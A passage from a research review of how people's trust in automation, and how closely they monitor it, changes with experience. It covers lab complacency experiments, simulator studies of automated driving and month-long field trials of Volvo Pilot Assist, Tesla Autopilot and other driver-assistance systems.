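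### Failures that set off no alarm

In the spacecraft simulation, an alarm signaled when the students should check. Someone supervising an autopilot often has no such prompt and must decide when to look. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied this kind of monitoring in two experiments. Participants flew a simulated flight task by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

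Participants monitored the system less well as they gained experience with it, and when the displays were more demanding to monitor. When the automation was more reliable, they trusted it more but monitored it less well. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), which appears to cover the same two studies, adds that performance on the more demanding displays kept falling as experience grew. People who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well overall.

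The decline ran over several sessions, so tiredness is unlikely to explain it. Bailey and Scerbo measured how well users detected failures, not how much they checked, so their results are good evidence that experienced users detect rare failures less well, but weaker evidence that they check less.

The alarm may explain much of the difference between these results and the steady checking in the spacecraft simulation. Experience could make people monitor less on their own initiative without reducing the checks they make in response to a signal. For example, a pilot who has to read the mode display after every selection is prompted by the selection itself, but nothing similar prompts checks of that display during a long cruise. This explanation remains a guess because the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways. Testing it would require comparing prompted and unprompted checks in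 the same task.

Muir and Moray also found that operators who trusted an automated control system more monitored it less. Trust may lead people to check less, and checking less may also sustain trust, because people who check less see fewer faults.

Personality may also play a part. Gawron's review of complacency research, *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), describes an experiment in which 40 students watched an automated system for failures in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Students who scored above the median on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation were worse at detecting failures. They also tended to describe themselves as easily bored, so boredom may explain their poor monitoring as much as trust does. If some people stop checking early and others never stop, average checking could decline smoothly even though hardly any individual's does.

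### How trust changes after a fault

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray carried out the best-known experiment on how faults change trust. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to the automation. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust after every trial. A pump responded wrongly on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the plant worked well and fell substantially after each fault.

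Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In a model like this, the effect of a fault fades gradually. For example, if a fault lowered trust by 3 points and 80% of the remaining loss carried over from each trial to the next, trust would still be down by about 1.5 points after three trials and 0.3 points after ten.

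Faults were much more common in Yang and colleagues' own experiment. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures, then gave them 40 trials of picking the picture they had seen from a pair. On each trial, participants made an initial choice, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Trust changed more after the aid failed than after it succeeded.

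Even a sensible learner would lose more trust in an aid after a failure than they would gain after a success, a pattern researchers often call a negativity bias. Someone who has seen an aid give eight right answers and two wrong ones might estimate its reliability at 80%. One more right answer raises that estimate to about 82%, while one more wrong answer lowers it to about 73%. The failure changes the estimate four times as much because it is rarer and so more informative. To show a bias, researchers would have to find that failures lower trust by more than this.

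Some of Yang and colleagues' other results are better evidence of bias. The aid's failures lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, although a failure was just as informative about the aid when the participant ignored the aid and answered correctly. A driver who reacts this way would learn too little from near misses. If the steering drifts towards a kerb and the driver corrects it in time, the driver has as much reason to check the steering as if the car had hit the kerb. The aid's successes raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. That is easier to defend, since the aid had succeeded where the participant found the task hard.

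Participants in this experiment could work out after every trial whether the aid had been right, without checking anything. But people supervising an autopilot may never learn about a failure they didn't look for, so they can go on trusting a system that has already failed several times.

People don't always use automation less when they trust it less. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students had to sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting to automation. The share of students using the automation did not fall after it failed, though only 35% to 50% had been using it beforehand, which left less room for a fall. But in a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept the automation on the whole time it was failing.

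### Experienced aviators and short tasks

Trained operators might behave differently from students. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each completed four 10-minute blocks of a simulation in which they tracked a target, managed fuel, answered radio calls and responded to warning lights. When the estimated workload was high, the automation took over some of these tasks automatically in two blocks, and in the other two it suggested doing so and let the aviator decide. The researchers also varied whether a panel explained what the automation was doing.

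The researchers call these blocks sessions, but the blocks seem to have been parts of a single sitting, and the report gives no effect of their order. The researchers varied the order of the conditions from one aviator to the next, which stops practice from favouring any one condition. As a result, though, the averages for the four conditions can't be used to tell whether the aviators looked at the automation less by the fourth block.

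The eye-tracking results show that the system's design can strongly affect where aviators look, even over such a short time. With the panel visible, the aviators spent about 33% of their viewing time on the automated fuel task if the system had taken it over without asking, but only 14% if they had agreed to hand it over. Without the panel, the figures were 18% and 12%. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But the automation performed the fuel task equally well in all four conditions, with a target score of only 80%. Without a standard for how much looking that level of performance requires, 14% could equally be too little. The researchers note that trust may change over longer periods and call for studies that follow people over extended use.

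People can miss even large differences between systems when they use them only briefly. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 Army drone operators a target-detection aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate, but did not get the clear difference in trust they wanted. An operator may need many more than a few dozen alerts to tell two such aids apart. Manzey and colleagues similarly note that effects that take months or years to develop in real jobs had only a few hours to appear in their own experiments.

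Laboratory tasks also change people's reasons for checking. Nobody gets hurt if a student misses a fault, so students have less reason to check than pilots or drivers do. But they have just been trained, have instructions to verify everything and know that someone is recording the results, which all give them more reason to check. Because these influences work in opposite directions, a figure such as 92% is a poor guide to how often a driver checks the steering on the way to work. The effect of an early mistake is more likely to carry over to aircraft and cars, because both groups had the same training, instructions and risks.

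## Simulator and test-route studies of repeated drives

In the spacecraft experiments, students who had seen the aid make one early mistake were less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis later. To find out whether drivers react similarly, researchers have to bring the same people back for several drives. Most such studies measure checking by where drivers look, so they miss cases where drivers deliberately test the system.

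### Five drives with partial automation

The closest parallel to the laboratory work is a pair of driving studies from the Technical University of Munich, published in *Human Factors* in 2026. Across the two studies, 45 people each completed five 25-minute urban drives, one to two days apart. Only participants in the second study encountered system limits during their drives. In the last drive of both studies, the automation failed without any announcement.

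Drivers had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, and this stayed steady from drive to drive. But as they gained experience, a smaller share of their looks went to the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel. New users have to learn what its symbols mean, so some of the early looks were probably more for learning than for checking. Dropping those looks makes little difference in a system failure, when the display looks normal anyway. It could matter more if the automation switches itself off and the driver misses the change of symbol.

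Looks away from the road also tended to get longer, although the researchers did not test this trend statistically. If the trend is real, it matters more than the steady 20%, because longer looks leave more time for a hazard to develop unseen, even when the total time looking away is the same.

The steady 20% may also be partly due to the car's driver-monitoring system, which limited how long participants could look away. Drivers who felt ready to look away more had little chance to do so. The studies therefore can't establish that people would keep watching the road this much without the system. This kind of limit also may not hold for long. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Gershon, Haus and colleagues, 2025), drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month learned the sequence of attention reminders and fitted other activities into the gaps.

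### Announced limits and the silent failure

The two studies differed more clearly in how drivers responded to the failure in the fifth drive than in their glances. Among drivers who had encountered no system limits, 86% intervened only after passing the speed sign, and two collided. Those who had encountered limits reacted faster; 65% intervened that late, and one collided.

This resembles the benefit of an early mistake in the spacecraft simulation, but the evidence is weaker. If the 45 drivers were split about evenly, the gap between 86% and 65% is about five people, which could be due to chance. A difference of one collision is almost no evidence. The comparison is also between two studies, so other differences between them could have contributed.

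If the effect is real, it could come from doubt about the automation or from practice, as could the benefit of the aid's early mistake. Practice in taking over would make drivers quicker once they had noticed something wrong. The steady share of time spent looking away fits practice somewhat better, since more doubtful drivers should have watched the road more, but the driver-monitoring system makes this hard to judge. A cleaner test would have some drivers take over for reasons unrelated to the system's abilities, such as a planned exit. They would get the same practice with the controls but no new reason to doubt the automation.

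About two thirds of the drivers reacted late, even with experience of the system's limits. Reaching those limits teaches drivers that the car warns them when it needs help, so some may have been waiting for a warning when the system failed without one.

### Trust between drives

The Munich researchers asked for trust ratings before and after every drive, so they could separate changes in trust during drives from changes during breaks. Trust fell slightly during the breaks. Studies that collect ratings only after each drive can't detect this, because drivers have always just used the system when they give a rating.

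Trust may have fallen between drives because drivers forgot some of what they had seen, or because the good mood after a smooth drive wore off. People may also be more cautious when they are about to hand over control than when they have just done so safely. Or drivers may have allowed for the possibility that the system had changed since they last used it, as the theory of changing systems recommends. If so, trust should fall further over a longer break, but the studies can't test this because all the breaks lasted one or two days.

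Any effect on checking was small. Drivers returned with slightly less trust but did not spend noticeably more of the next drive looking at the road. However, an average over 25 minutes could hide extra checks in the first few minutes. To find them, researchers would need to compare the start of each drive with the end of the previous one.

### How quickly trust settles

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) followed drivers for longer, on a real road. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a chosen speed and keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. Fifteen people who had never used it read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust, acceptance and learning rose steeply at first, levelled off after the fifth drive (185 km and about three and a half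 hours in total) and did not decline with further use.

The researchers describe these curves with the power law of learning, according to which each further round of practice adds less than the one before. A simple version for trust after the nth drive is

trust = A − B/n^k,

where A is the level that trust approaches, B is the distance still to go after the first drive, and k sets how quickly that distance shrinks. Suppose A is 6 on a seven-point scale, B is 2 and k is 1. Trust is then 4 after the first drive, 5 after the second, 5.6 after the fifth and 5.8 after the tenth. The second drive adds a full point, while the last five drives together add only 0.2.

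A power law never becomes completely flat, so the drive at which trust "stabilises" depends partly on how small a change the researchers can detect. With 15 drivers, they could easily miss a rise of 0.2. Checking might also keep changing after trust appears to settle. In the theory of checking, the less confident user gives their first opinion only as much weight as one hour of experience and begins by checking every 10 minutes. After three and a half fault-free hours, this user should expect failures 78% less often than at the start and check every 21 minutes. After seven hours, or roughly ten of Beggiato's drives, the expected failure rate has fallen only a little further, to 88% below its starting level, but the best interval has grown by another third, to 28 minutes.

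Other studies found that learning levelled off at different points. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) reviews several of them. Forster and colleagues found in 2019 that drivers' handling of a more automated system stabilised after the second of five blocks, and in 2020 that most drivers had a stable understanding of such a system by the fifth use. In a month-long study of adaptive cruise control by Weinberger and colleagues, most drivers said that they had become comfortable after about two weeks or 2,800 km, which is 15 times the distance in Beggiato and colleagues' study. Everyday driving brings new roads, weather and traffic, while someone on the tenth trip along one test route has already seen most of the conditions there. Drivers can probably learn to operate a system in an hour or two, but they need much longer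 to learn where it works.

### Warnings that fade

Trust levelled off in Beggiato and colleagues' study, but the drivers' knowledge of the system changed. Limitations they had read about in the manual but never met on the road tended to drop out of their mental model, meaning their picture of what the system does and when it fails. A driver who has forgotten that the sensors work poorly in some situation has no reason to check more carefully there.

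In a simulator experiment in Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, three groups of 17 people read different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control before driving a 56 km stretch of motorway three times within six weeks. One group read a correct description. Another read an idealised one that left out the system's problems, and the third read about problems that never occurred.

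Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although they met the same failures as everyone else. It also grew, from a lower starting level, among drivers whose description had exaggerated the problems. Drivers who had read the idealised description lost trust over the three drives and did not regain it. Failures seem to do little harm to trust when drivers expect them, whereas an unexpected failure shows that the description was wrong and makes drivers wonder what else it left out.

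The experiment also came closer than most to measuring checking in particular situations. Participants did a visual search task while driving, and the researchers recorded how often they completed it. A driver who expects trouble should put the task aside and watch the road. The correctly informed drivers did this from the first time they met a situation where the system might fail. Drivers who had not read about the problems did it only after experiencing one. The measure misses quick glances between searches, and drivers might put the task aside for other reasons. But it shows caution changing with the situation, which an average over a whole drive would hide.

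Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred had already become less cautious in those situations by the second drive. This was sensible, since the warnings were false. But a true warning about a rare limitation looks the same to a driver who hasn't encountered that limitation yet. Forgetting was just as evident in the road study, where the manual was accurate. This suggests that a general warning at the start will not keep people checking for long, at least if nothing in their later experience supports it. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders of the limitations instead.

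### Conditional automation

Many of the longest simulator studies use conditional automation, which lets drivers stop watching the road until the car asks for help. A driver who reads a book in the meantime is using the system as its makers intended, whereas a driver who watches the road less under partial automation may be neglecting a duty. Because nobody asks drivers to monitor conditional automation, their glances at the road are a better guide to how much people check of their own accord.

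In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019), 49 people, mainly staff and postgraduates at the University of Nottingham, made the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. Each journey took about half an hour, and the car could drive itself for roughly 20 minutes of that time, on a dual carriageway. Participants could bring whatever they liked to pass the time. Over 80% used their phones, and a few slept.

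On Monday the drivers spent about a third of the automated time looking at the road. By Friday this had fallen below 20%. They trusted the car from the start, rating their trust at an average of 5.4 out of 7 on the first day, and trust was significantly higher on each of the last three days than on the second.

On the fourth day, bad weather forced an emergency handover. Drivers normally had a minute's notice that they would need to drive, followed by a takeover request 10 seconds before the change of control. This time they had only 10 seconds' notice, with an urgent alarm. They rated the drive as much more demanding, and their ratings were still higher on Friday than on the first three days. Yet their trust did not fall, and on Friday they were still looking at the road less than 20% of the time.

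That result seems to contradict the laboratory finding that faults lower trust, possibly because the car had asked for help before the driver had to act. Large and colleagues had told participants to expect such requests, so the emergency may have strengthened their belief that the car would always warn them. Their trust might have suffered more if the car had driven on into the bad weather without an alarm.

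A glance at the road of about half a second may be enough to reassure a driver, but taking over requires more. On the first day, drivers drifted about two metres from the centre of the lane within a few seconds of resuming control, and on average they were still outside the lane after 10 seconds. By the last two days they stayed within it. Their takeovers improved even though they were watching the road less, and a study that measured only glances or only takeovers would have missed one of these changes.

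Some participants also had a display showing the health of the car's sensors, which occasionally changed from green to amber for around 30 seconds for no visible reason. In the emergency, drivers with this display had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the others. The amber periods might have kept them somewhat doubtful and therefore more alert. But the display also turned red during the emergency, so they may have reacted sooner because of this extra signal.

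### Six sessions in the L3Pilot project

L3Pilot, a European research project on automated driving, ran three studies of repeated use. In the driving simulator study, *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020) invited 31 drivers to six sessions on separate days. The simulated car could drive itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h, change lanes and overtake. It warned drivers 15 seconds before it reached its limits and stopped safely if they did not respond. The researchers told participants they did not have to pay attention to the driving while the system was on.

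Participants could switch the system off, but they used it for about 90% of the time it was available, and this did not change with experience. Their behavior while it was on did change, which usage rates, like the disengagement logs described earlier, do not record. The share of automated driving time they spent on activities involving their hands, such as browsing on a phone, rose from 32% in the first session to 63% in the sixth. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 30% to 20% by the fourth session and then stayed there.

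The Nottingham and L3Pilot studies produced surprisingly similar figures despite using different simulators, roads and ways of measuring gaze. In both, people who had no duty to watch the road began by watching it about a third of the time, and this fell to about a fifth within a week's worth of drives. Some of the remaining looks may have been out of boredom or habit, but some were clearly selective. In L3Pilot, drivers looked at the road about five percentage points more while the car was overtaking than while it was following its lane, and this difference did not shrink as their overall looking declined. They seem to have checked less overall while still remembering which moments needed more checking.

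Metz and colleagues suggest that drivers look away more because they trust the system more, though they accept that the direction of causation is unclear. Their results make a simple link doubtful, because trust peaked in the fourth session and then declined, but drivers did not go back to watching the road as much as before. The drop in trust may have been too small to matter. Or drivers may have found better things to do and settled into that routine by the fourth session. If so, making drivers doubt the system again might not be enough to restore the old level of checking.

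Takeovers did not improve in the same way as in Nottingham. After a request, drivers looked at the road in under a second and took control in three to four seconds, but they reacted slightly more slowly in the second session. When the navigation system announced a motorway exit or intersection in advance, they often took over before the request. They had 15 seconds to respond and faced no very dangerous situations, so they had little reason to become faster. Woerle (2021) presents a larger version of the study, with 60 drivers, that compared conditional automation with Level 4, in which the car can bring itself to safety without relying on the driver. Reaction times grew longer over the sessions only with Level 4, so people may stay readier to take over when they know they will have to.

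Another L3Pilot study took place on real motorways. In *Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Zerbe (2021) describes a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden second driver in the car stood in for the automation. This method exposes participants to real traffic before a suitable system exists, but they are learning to trust a trained human, who may drive more smoothly than a machine and make different mistakes. In *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues concluded from the project's studies of repeated use that drivers got used to the automation and came to trust it.

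### What the designs control and leave out

Following the same people from drive to drive removes many of the problems of comparing new users with experienced owners. Few people drop out of these studies. The Nottingham study lost only three of its 52 recruits, all to simulator sickness. The software also stays the same unless the researchers change it. The L3Pilot researchers varied the order of the drives among participants, so an easy road in the last session can't explain why people looked at the road less. They also left two monotonous 90-minute drives out of the comparison, which reduces the influence of drowsiness.

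Repeated sessions can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the automation. By a fifth visit, participants have got used to the simulator and the researchers, and have learned that nothing bad usually happens there. Large and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the simulator might explain some of their participants' growing sense of understanding. The L3Pilot researchers guarded against this by giving everyone extensive simulator training beforehand. As in the laboratory tasks, a missed fault in a simulator also hurts nobody, which may reduce checking.

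Total exposure was short, too. The five Munich drives lasted just over two hours in total, about as long as the longest sessions in the spacecraft experiment, although spread over more days. Beggiato and colleagues' ten drives lasted about seven hours in total, which a commuter could exceed in two weeks. Because the Munich failure came at the end, the researchers could not observe whether the drivers who experienced it checked more on the next drive, or how many drives any increase lasted.

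## Month-long trials on public roads

For a field trial, researchers fit a car with cameras, lend it to someone for a month or so and ask them to drive as they normally would. The drivers decide when to switch the automation on, and they may eat, answer the phone or get stuck in traffic along the way. The researchers can't control what happens on the road or safely stage a system failure. They mostly infer how well drivers are checking the automation from signs of inattention, such as a phone in the hand, eyes off the road, hands off the wheel or frequent attention reminders from the car.

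### Ten drivers and a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, ran several of these trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In one, reported in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that also steers. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

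After a month of using Volvo's Pilot Assist, the drivers in an IIHS study were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures come from the correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS found errors in the coding of the Volvo footage after publishing its first results, and the researchers recoded all of it.

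The figure of 17 probably describes a different comparison. In *Rinse and repeat*, a later analysis of these drivers, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of hands-free driving in the second fortnight were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The odds with Pilot Assist were just under 10 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first.

The drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist, doing so for 0.5% of the time in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second. The analysis covered motorways and similar roads, and its data for the second fortnight included only about an hour of Pilot Assist footage across all ten drivers. In that hour, they had both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes in total, or about 20 episodes of 11 seconds each. The increase was statistically significant, but one or two relaxed drivers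 could have produced most of it.

With adaptive cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver, drivers were about as disengaged as in manual driving, or less so. Having to steer may keep people looking at the road, though the evidence is mixed. Reagan and colleagues cite *Behavior Change over Time When Driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2022), another four-week trial with ten volunteers, as evidence that drivers do more side activities with adaptive cruise control than without it.

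### Three groups of Volvo drivers

*Rinse and repeat* compares three groups, A, B and C, who drove the same two Volvos at different times between 2016 and 2019. Group A is the sample from the 2021 paper, since the researchers describe that paper as an analysis of an earlier version of group A's data. The comparison therefore adds 19 drivers, and group A's results do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

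The table shows how each group changed from the first fortnight to the second. Distraction here means handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, drinking, grooming, reading, or reaching for things.

| Group | Time distracted, manual driving | Time distracted, Pilot Assist | Both hands off, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 0.5% → 6.2% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
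| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | 1.5% → 2.0% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

Groups A and B behaved much as the theory of checking predicts. In the first fortnight they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, which suggests that they were monitoring the unfamiliar system closely. By the second fortnight they were more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

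The evidence for this change is weak, though. Distraction rose in both groups, but only Group B's rise was statistically significant. That rise came entirely from activities such as eating and grooming, while the group's use of phones and controls fell. Group B had only about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist footage in the second fortnight, so these activities took up less than nine minutes, and one driver eating a long meal could account for much of that time.

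Both groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight. If cautious drivers tried it and gave it up, as Reagan and colleagues think some did, the later footage over-represents people who were comfortable with it. Average distraction could then rise even if no driver became less careful.

From the first two weeks onwards, drivers in Group C were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. The group differed from the others in at least its software, training and amount of driving.

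Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during routine maintenance, though the researchers hadn't asked them to. Until the June 2017 update, which came between groups A and B, Pilot Assist often stopped steering in tunnels, on sharp curves and at exits without lane markings. Afterwards it steered almost continuously on a 60-mile route where it used to drop out. Group A therefore probably saw many more of the system's limits than group B did, yet both groups started carefully and then relaxed. The dropouts don't seem to have kept group A attentive, although the samples are too small to be sure.

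The July 2018 update, just before group C's trial, made the reminders to hold the wheel more conspicuous, with a red symbol and repeated tones. This probably explains why group C's hands-free episodes lasted only about 4 seconds on average. It doesn't obviously explain the group's distraction, unless drivers felt safer doing other things because a louder alarm would alert them.

Training is a more likely cause. Groups A and B heard scripts based largely on Volvo's material, which stressed where the system works and its limits. Group C heard about the system's benefits, and a researcher demonstrated it on the road before they tried it. Similarly, in Beggiato's simulator experiment, drivers who hadn't read about a system's problems didn't put their side task aside when a problem arose until they had already experienced one.

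The amount of driving could matter just as much. In the footage analysed, the average driver used Pilot Assist for about 16 minutes over the month in group A and 18 minutes in group B. Group C averaged two hours in the first fortnight, so these drivers would have passed the others' monthly total in about two days. They may have started as carefully as the other groups and relaxed within the first week, which a fortnightly average would hide. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues suggest in the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have led group C to adapt sooner.

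If exposure is the explanation, researchers should measure experience in hours of use rather than weeks of ownership. But learning about reliability can't easily explain how quickly groups A and B changed. In the earlier worked example, even a user with a weak initial opinion lengthens the interval between checks by only about 40% in the first fault-free hour. Groups A and B became more than three times as distracted after what may have been less than an hour of use each. They may have been getting used to the car and the cameras as well as the automation.

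How attentive group C appears also depends on the measure. Its drivers had at least one hand on the wheel about 98% of the time with Pilot Assist, so judged by their hands alone, they would have seemed more attentive than group A in the second fortnight. The distraction figure may overstate their inattention, because it includes simply holding a phone. Group C held a phone for 9% of all its driving, but manipulated one for less than 1% of its time with Pilot Assist. A driver holding a phone may still be watching the road, and the researchers did not report where the drivers were looking.

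### Learning the timing of the reminders

For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, and studied the attention reminders Autopilot gave them over a month. In the first stage, the car silently shows a symbol and a flashing blue light on its central display. If the driver doesn't respond, it adds sounds. In the last stage, it slows down and makes Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

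The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. The estimated rate of reminders that ended at the first stage rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts and ten drivers had none, so the fall in lockouts is weak evidence about drivers in general.

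In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. They were no faster at putting a hand back on the wheel after a reminder began, but they took both hands off again about a second sooner once it ended.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the sequence and timing of the reminders. The drivers let their attention lapse more often but usually responded before the reminder escalated. This learning was about the reminders rather than the autopilot. The car issues reminders based on sensor data about the driver, so a driver can respond promptly to hundreds of them without finding out whether the car would stop for a broken-down lorry.

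The two kinds of learning are easy to confuse because both come from driving without incident. A driver who looks up only when a reminder appears lets the software set the time between checks, whatever the driver knows about the system's reliability on that road. If the steering fails between reminders, the driver may have no prompt to look.

A reminder can also draw drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road about 77% of the time before first-stage reminders. This fell to 56% during the reminders, because they looked at the display instead, and returned to 74% afterwards. Glancing at the display may reassure drivers that nothing is wrong, but it isn't a check of what the car is doing in its lane.

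Between the first and fourth weeks, drivers' glances at the display around first-stage reminders fell by 8 percentage points, while their glances away from both the road and the display rose by 9. The Tesla's central display shows speed, navigation and entertainment as well as Autopilot's status, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop came from fewer checks of Autopilot. New users in the Munich simulator studies also looked less at the instrument cluster as they gained experience.

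The reminders may have helped, because frequent short lapses are probably safer than a few long ones. But Mueller and colleagues analysed only the reminders and the 10 seconds on either side of them, so they couldn't tell whether drivers were inattentive for more of the trip. The reminders are also an imprecise measure of inattention, because in about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel before the reminder began.

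### Commuters in Utah

A University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, found much less sign of a decline (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*). Thirty people with no experience of partial automation each borrowed one of five car models and commuted in it for six to eight weeks. Before and after this period, they drove with and without automation on two motorways near Salt Lake City, one straight and busy, the other winding through the mountains.

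During these test drives, a device on the driver's forearm vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Researchers usually take slower responses to mean that driving is using up more of a person's attention. The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

| Road and mode | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, manual | 431 | 419 |
| Straight road, automated | 476 | 439 |
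| Mountain road, manual | 435 | 434 |
| Mountain road, automated | 483 | 479 |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, which Strayer and colleagues took as a sign that drivers paid more attention to driving when supervising the car than when driving it themselves. After weeks of practice, the gap in response time between automated and manual driving shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but only from 48 to 45 on the mountain road. On this interpretation, attention to the automated drive fell only on the easier, straight road, where it was still higher than in manual driving.

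The test conditions may explain why these drivers seemed more attentive than the Volvo drivers. A researcher sat in the car and the participants wore electrodes, so they were unlikely to eat breakfast or browse on their phones. The test drives are better evidence of how well people can supervise a car when they have little else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, and the buzzer took very little attention.

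The electrodes recorded alpha power, a brain rhythm that gets stronger when people are less visually engaged. It didn't change significantly with automation or with practice. It was slightly lower on the mountain road than on the straight one, so it could detect some differences. But it didn't differ significantly between driving and sitting in a parked car while responding to the buzzer, so it could easily miss a modest decline in monitoring.

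The researchers also filmed the commutes, when nobody sat beside the driver. Throughout the trial, people used the automation more than 70% of the time, though they used it less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. The cars gave warnings more often as the weeks passed, as in the Tesla trial. Strayer and colleagues see this as a sign that drivers were monitoring in a more relaxed way. In their journal article on the commutes, *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues suggest that drivers may have been testing what the system could do. If so, they were mostly testing the warnings, because the cars gave them when drivers took their hands off the wheel or, in one model, their eyes off the road.

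The commuting study had an unusually good comparison because the researchers told participants not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Drivers texted more with automation than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the days without automation. People seem to switch the automation on when driving is easy, which is also when they feel able to text. Comparing automated driving with manual driving that people chose, as the Volvo trials did, can therefore make automation look more distracting than it is.

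Phone use rose over the weeks both with and without automation, so the drivers may simply have got used to the borrowed car. Texting was also very rare in the first week and fairly steady afterwards, perhaps because people were on their best behaviour at first. The Volvo results for groups A and B are harder to explain this way, because distraction rose much more with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but they are based on far less footage. In surveys, the Utah drivers said they grew more comfortable letting their minds wander while the automation was on, which a camera would probably miss.

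### A novelty phase

Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute proposed that drivers go through a novelty phase with a new system before forming long-term habits. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) summarises their comparison of two earlier field studies. In one, 30 people drove their own cars for about a year, and in the other, 120 people borrowed a car for four weeks.

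Using adaptive cruise control and steering assistance together raised the owners' odds of doing a side task by 50%, and by 80% for tasks that needed their eyes or hands. They also glanced longer and more often at things unrelated to driving. The borrowers, by contrast, did more side tasks and spent more time looking away from the road when they drove manually. The researchers think the borrowers may not yet have trusted the automation.

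Despite their apparent caution, the borrowers had significantly more safety-critical events, such as near misses, per unit of driving with the automation on than with it off. The owners showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the borrowers may have been exploring what the system could do and where it stopped working. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Driver assistance systems increase risky operator activities* quotes them as saying that the novelty phase includes "learning and testing" the system in real time.

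This is the closest these trials come to evidence of deliberate testing, and it would fit the theory because new users have the most to learn from a test. But the borrowers had only 24 of these events with the automation on, and the researchers inferred the testing from them rather than seeing it directly. Drivers who misunderstood the controls could have produced the same figures. The borrowers were also drowsy more often with the automation on than off, so they did not always pay close attention during the novelty phase.

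The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) says in a summary that experience results in overtrust and overreliance. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the owners and borrowers were different people. The owners had chosen their cars and had no formal training from the researchers, while the borrowers received detailed training on the systems. Either difference could have affected how much attention people paid. The Volvo trials are a better test in one respect, because they followed the same people from early to later use. The results for groups A and B fit a novelty phase, but if group C had one, it was too short to appear in a two-week average.

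### Combining the evidence

The largest review of this research, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. On average, people looked away from the road more and did more side tasks with partial automation than when driving manually, but their mental workload did not differ significantly.

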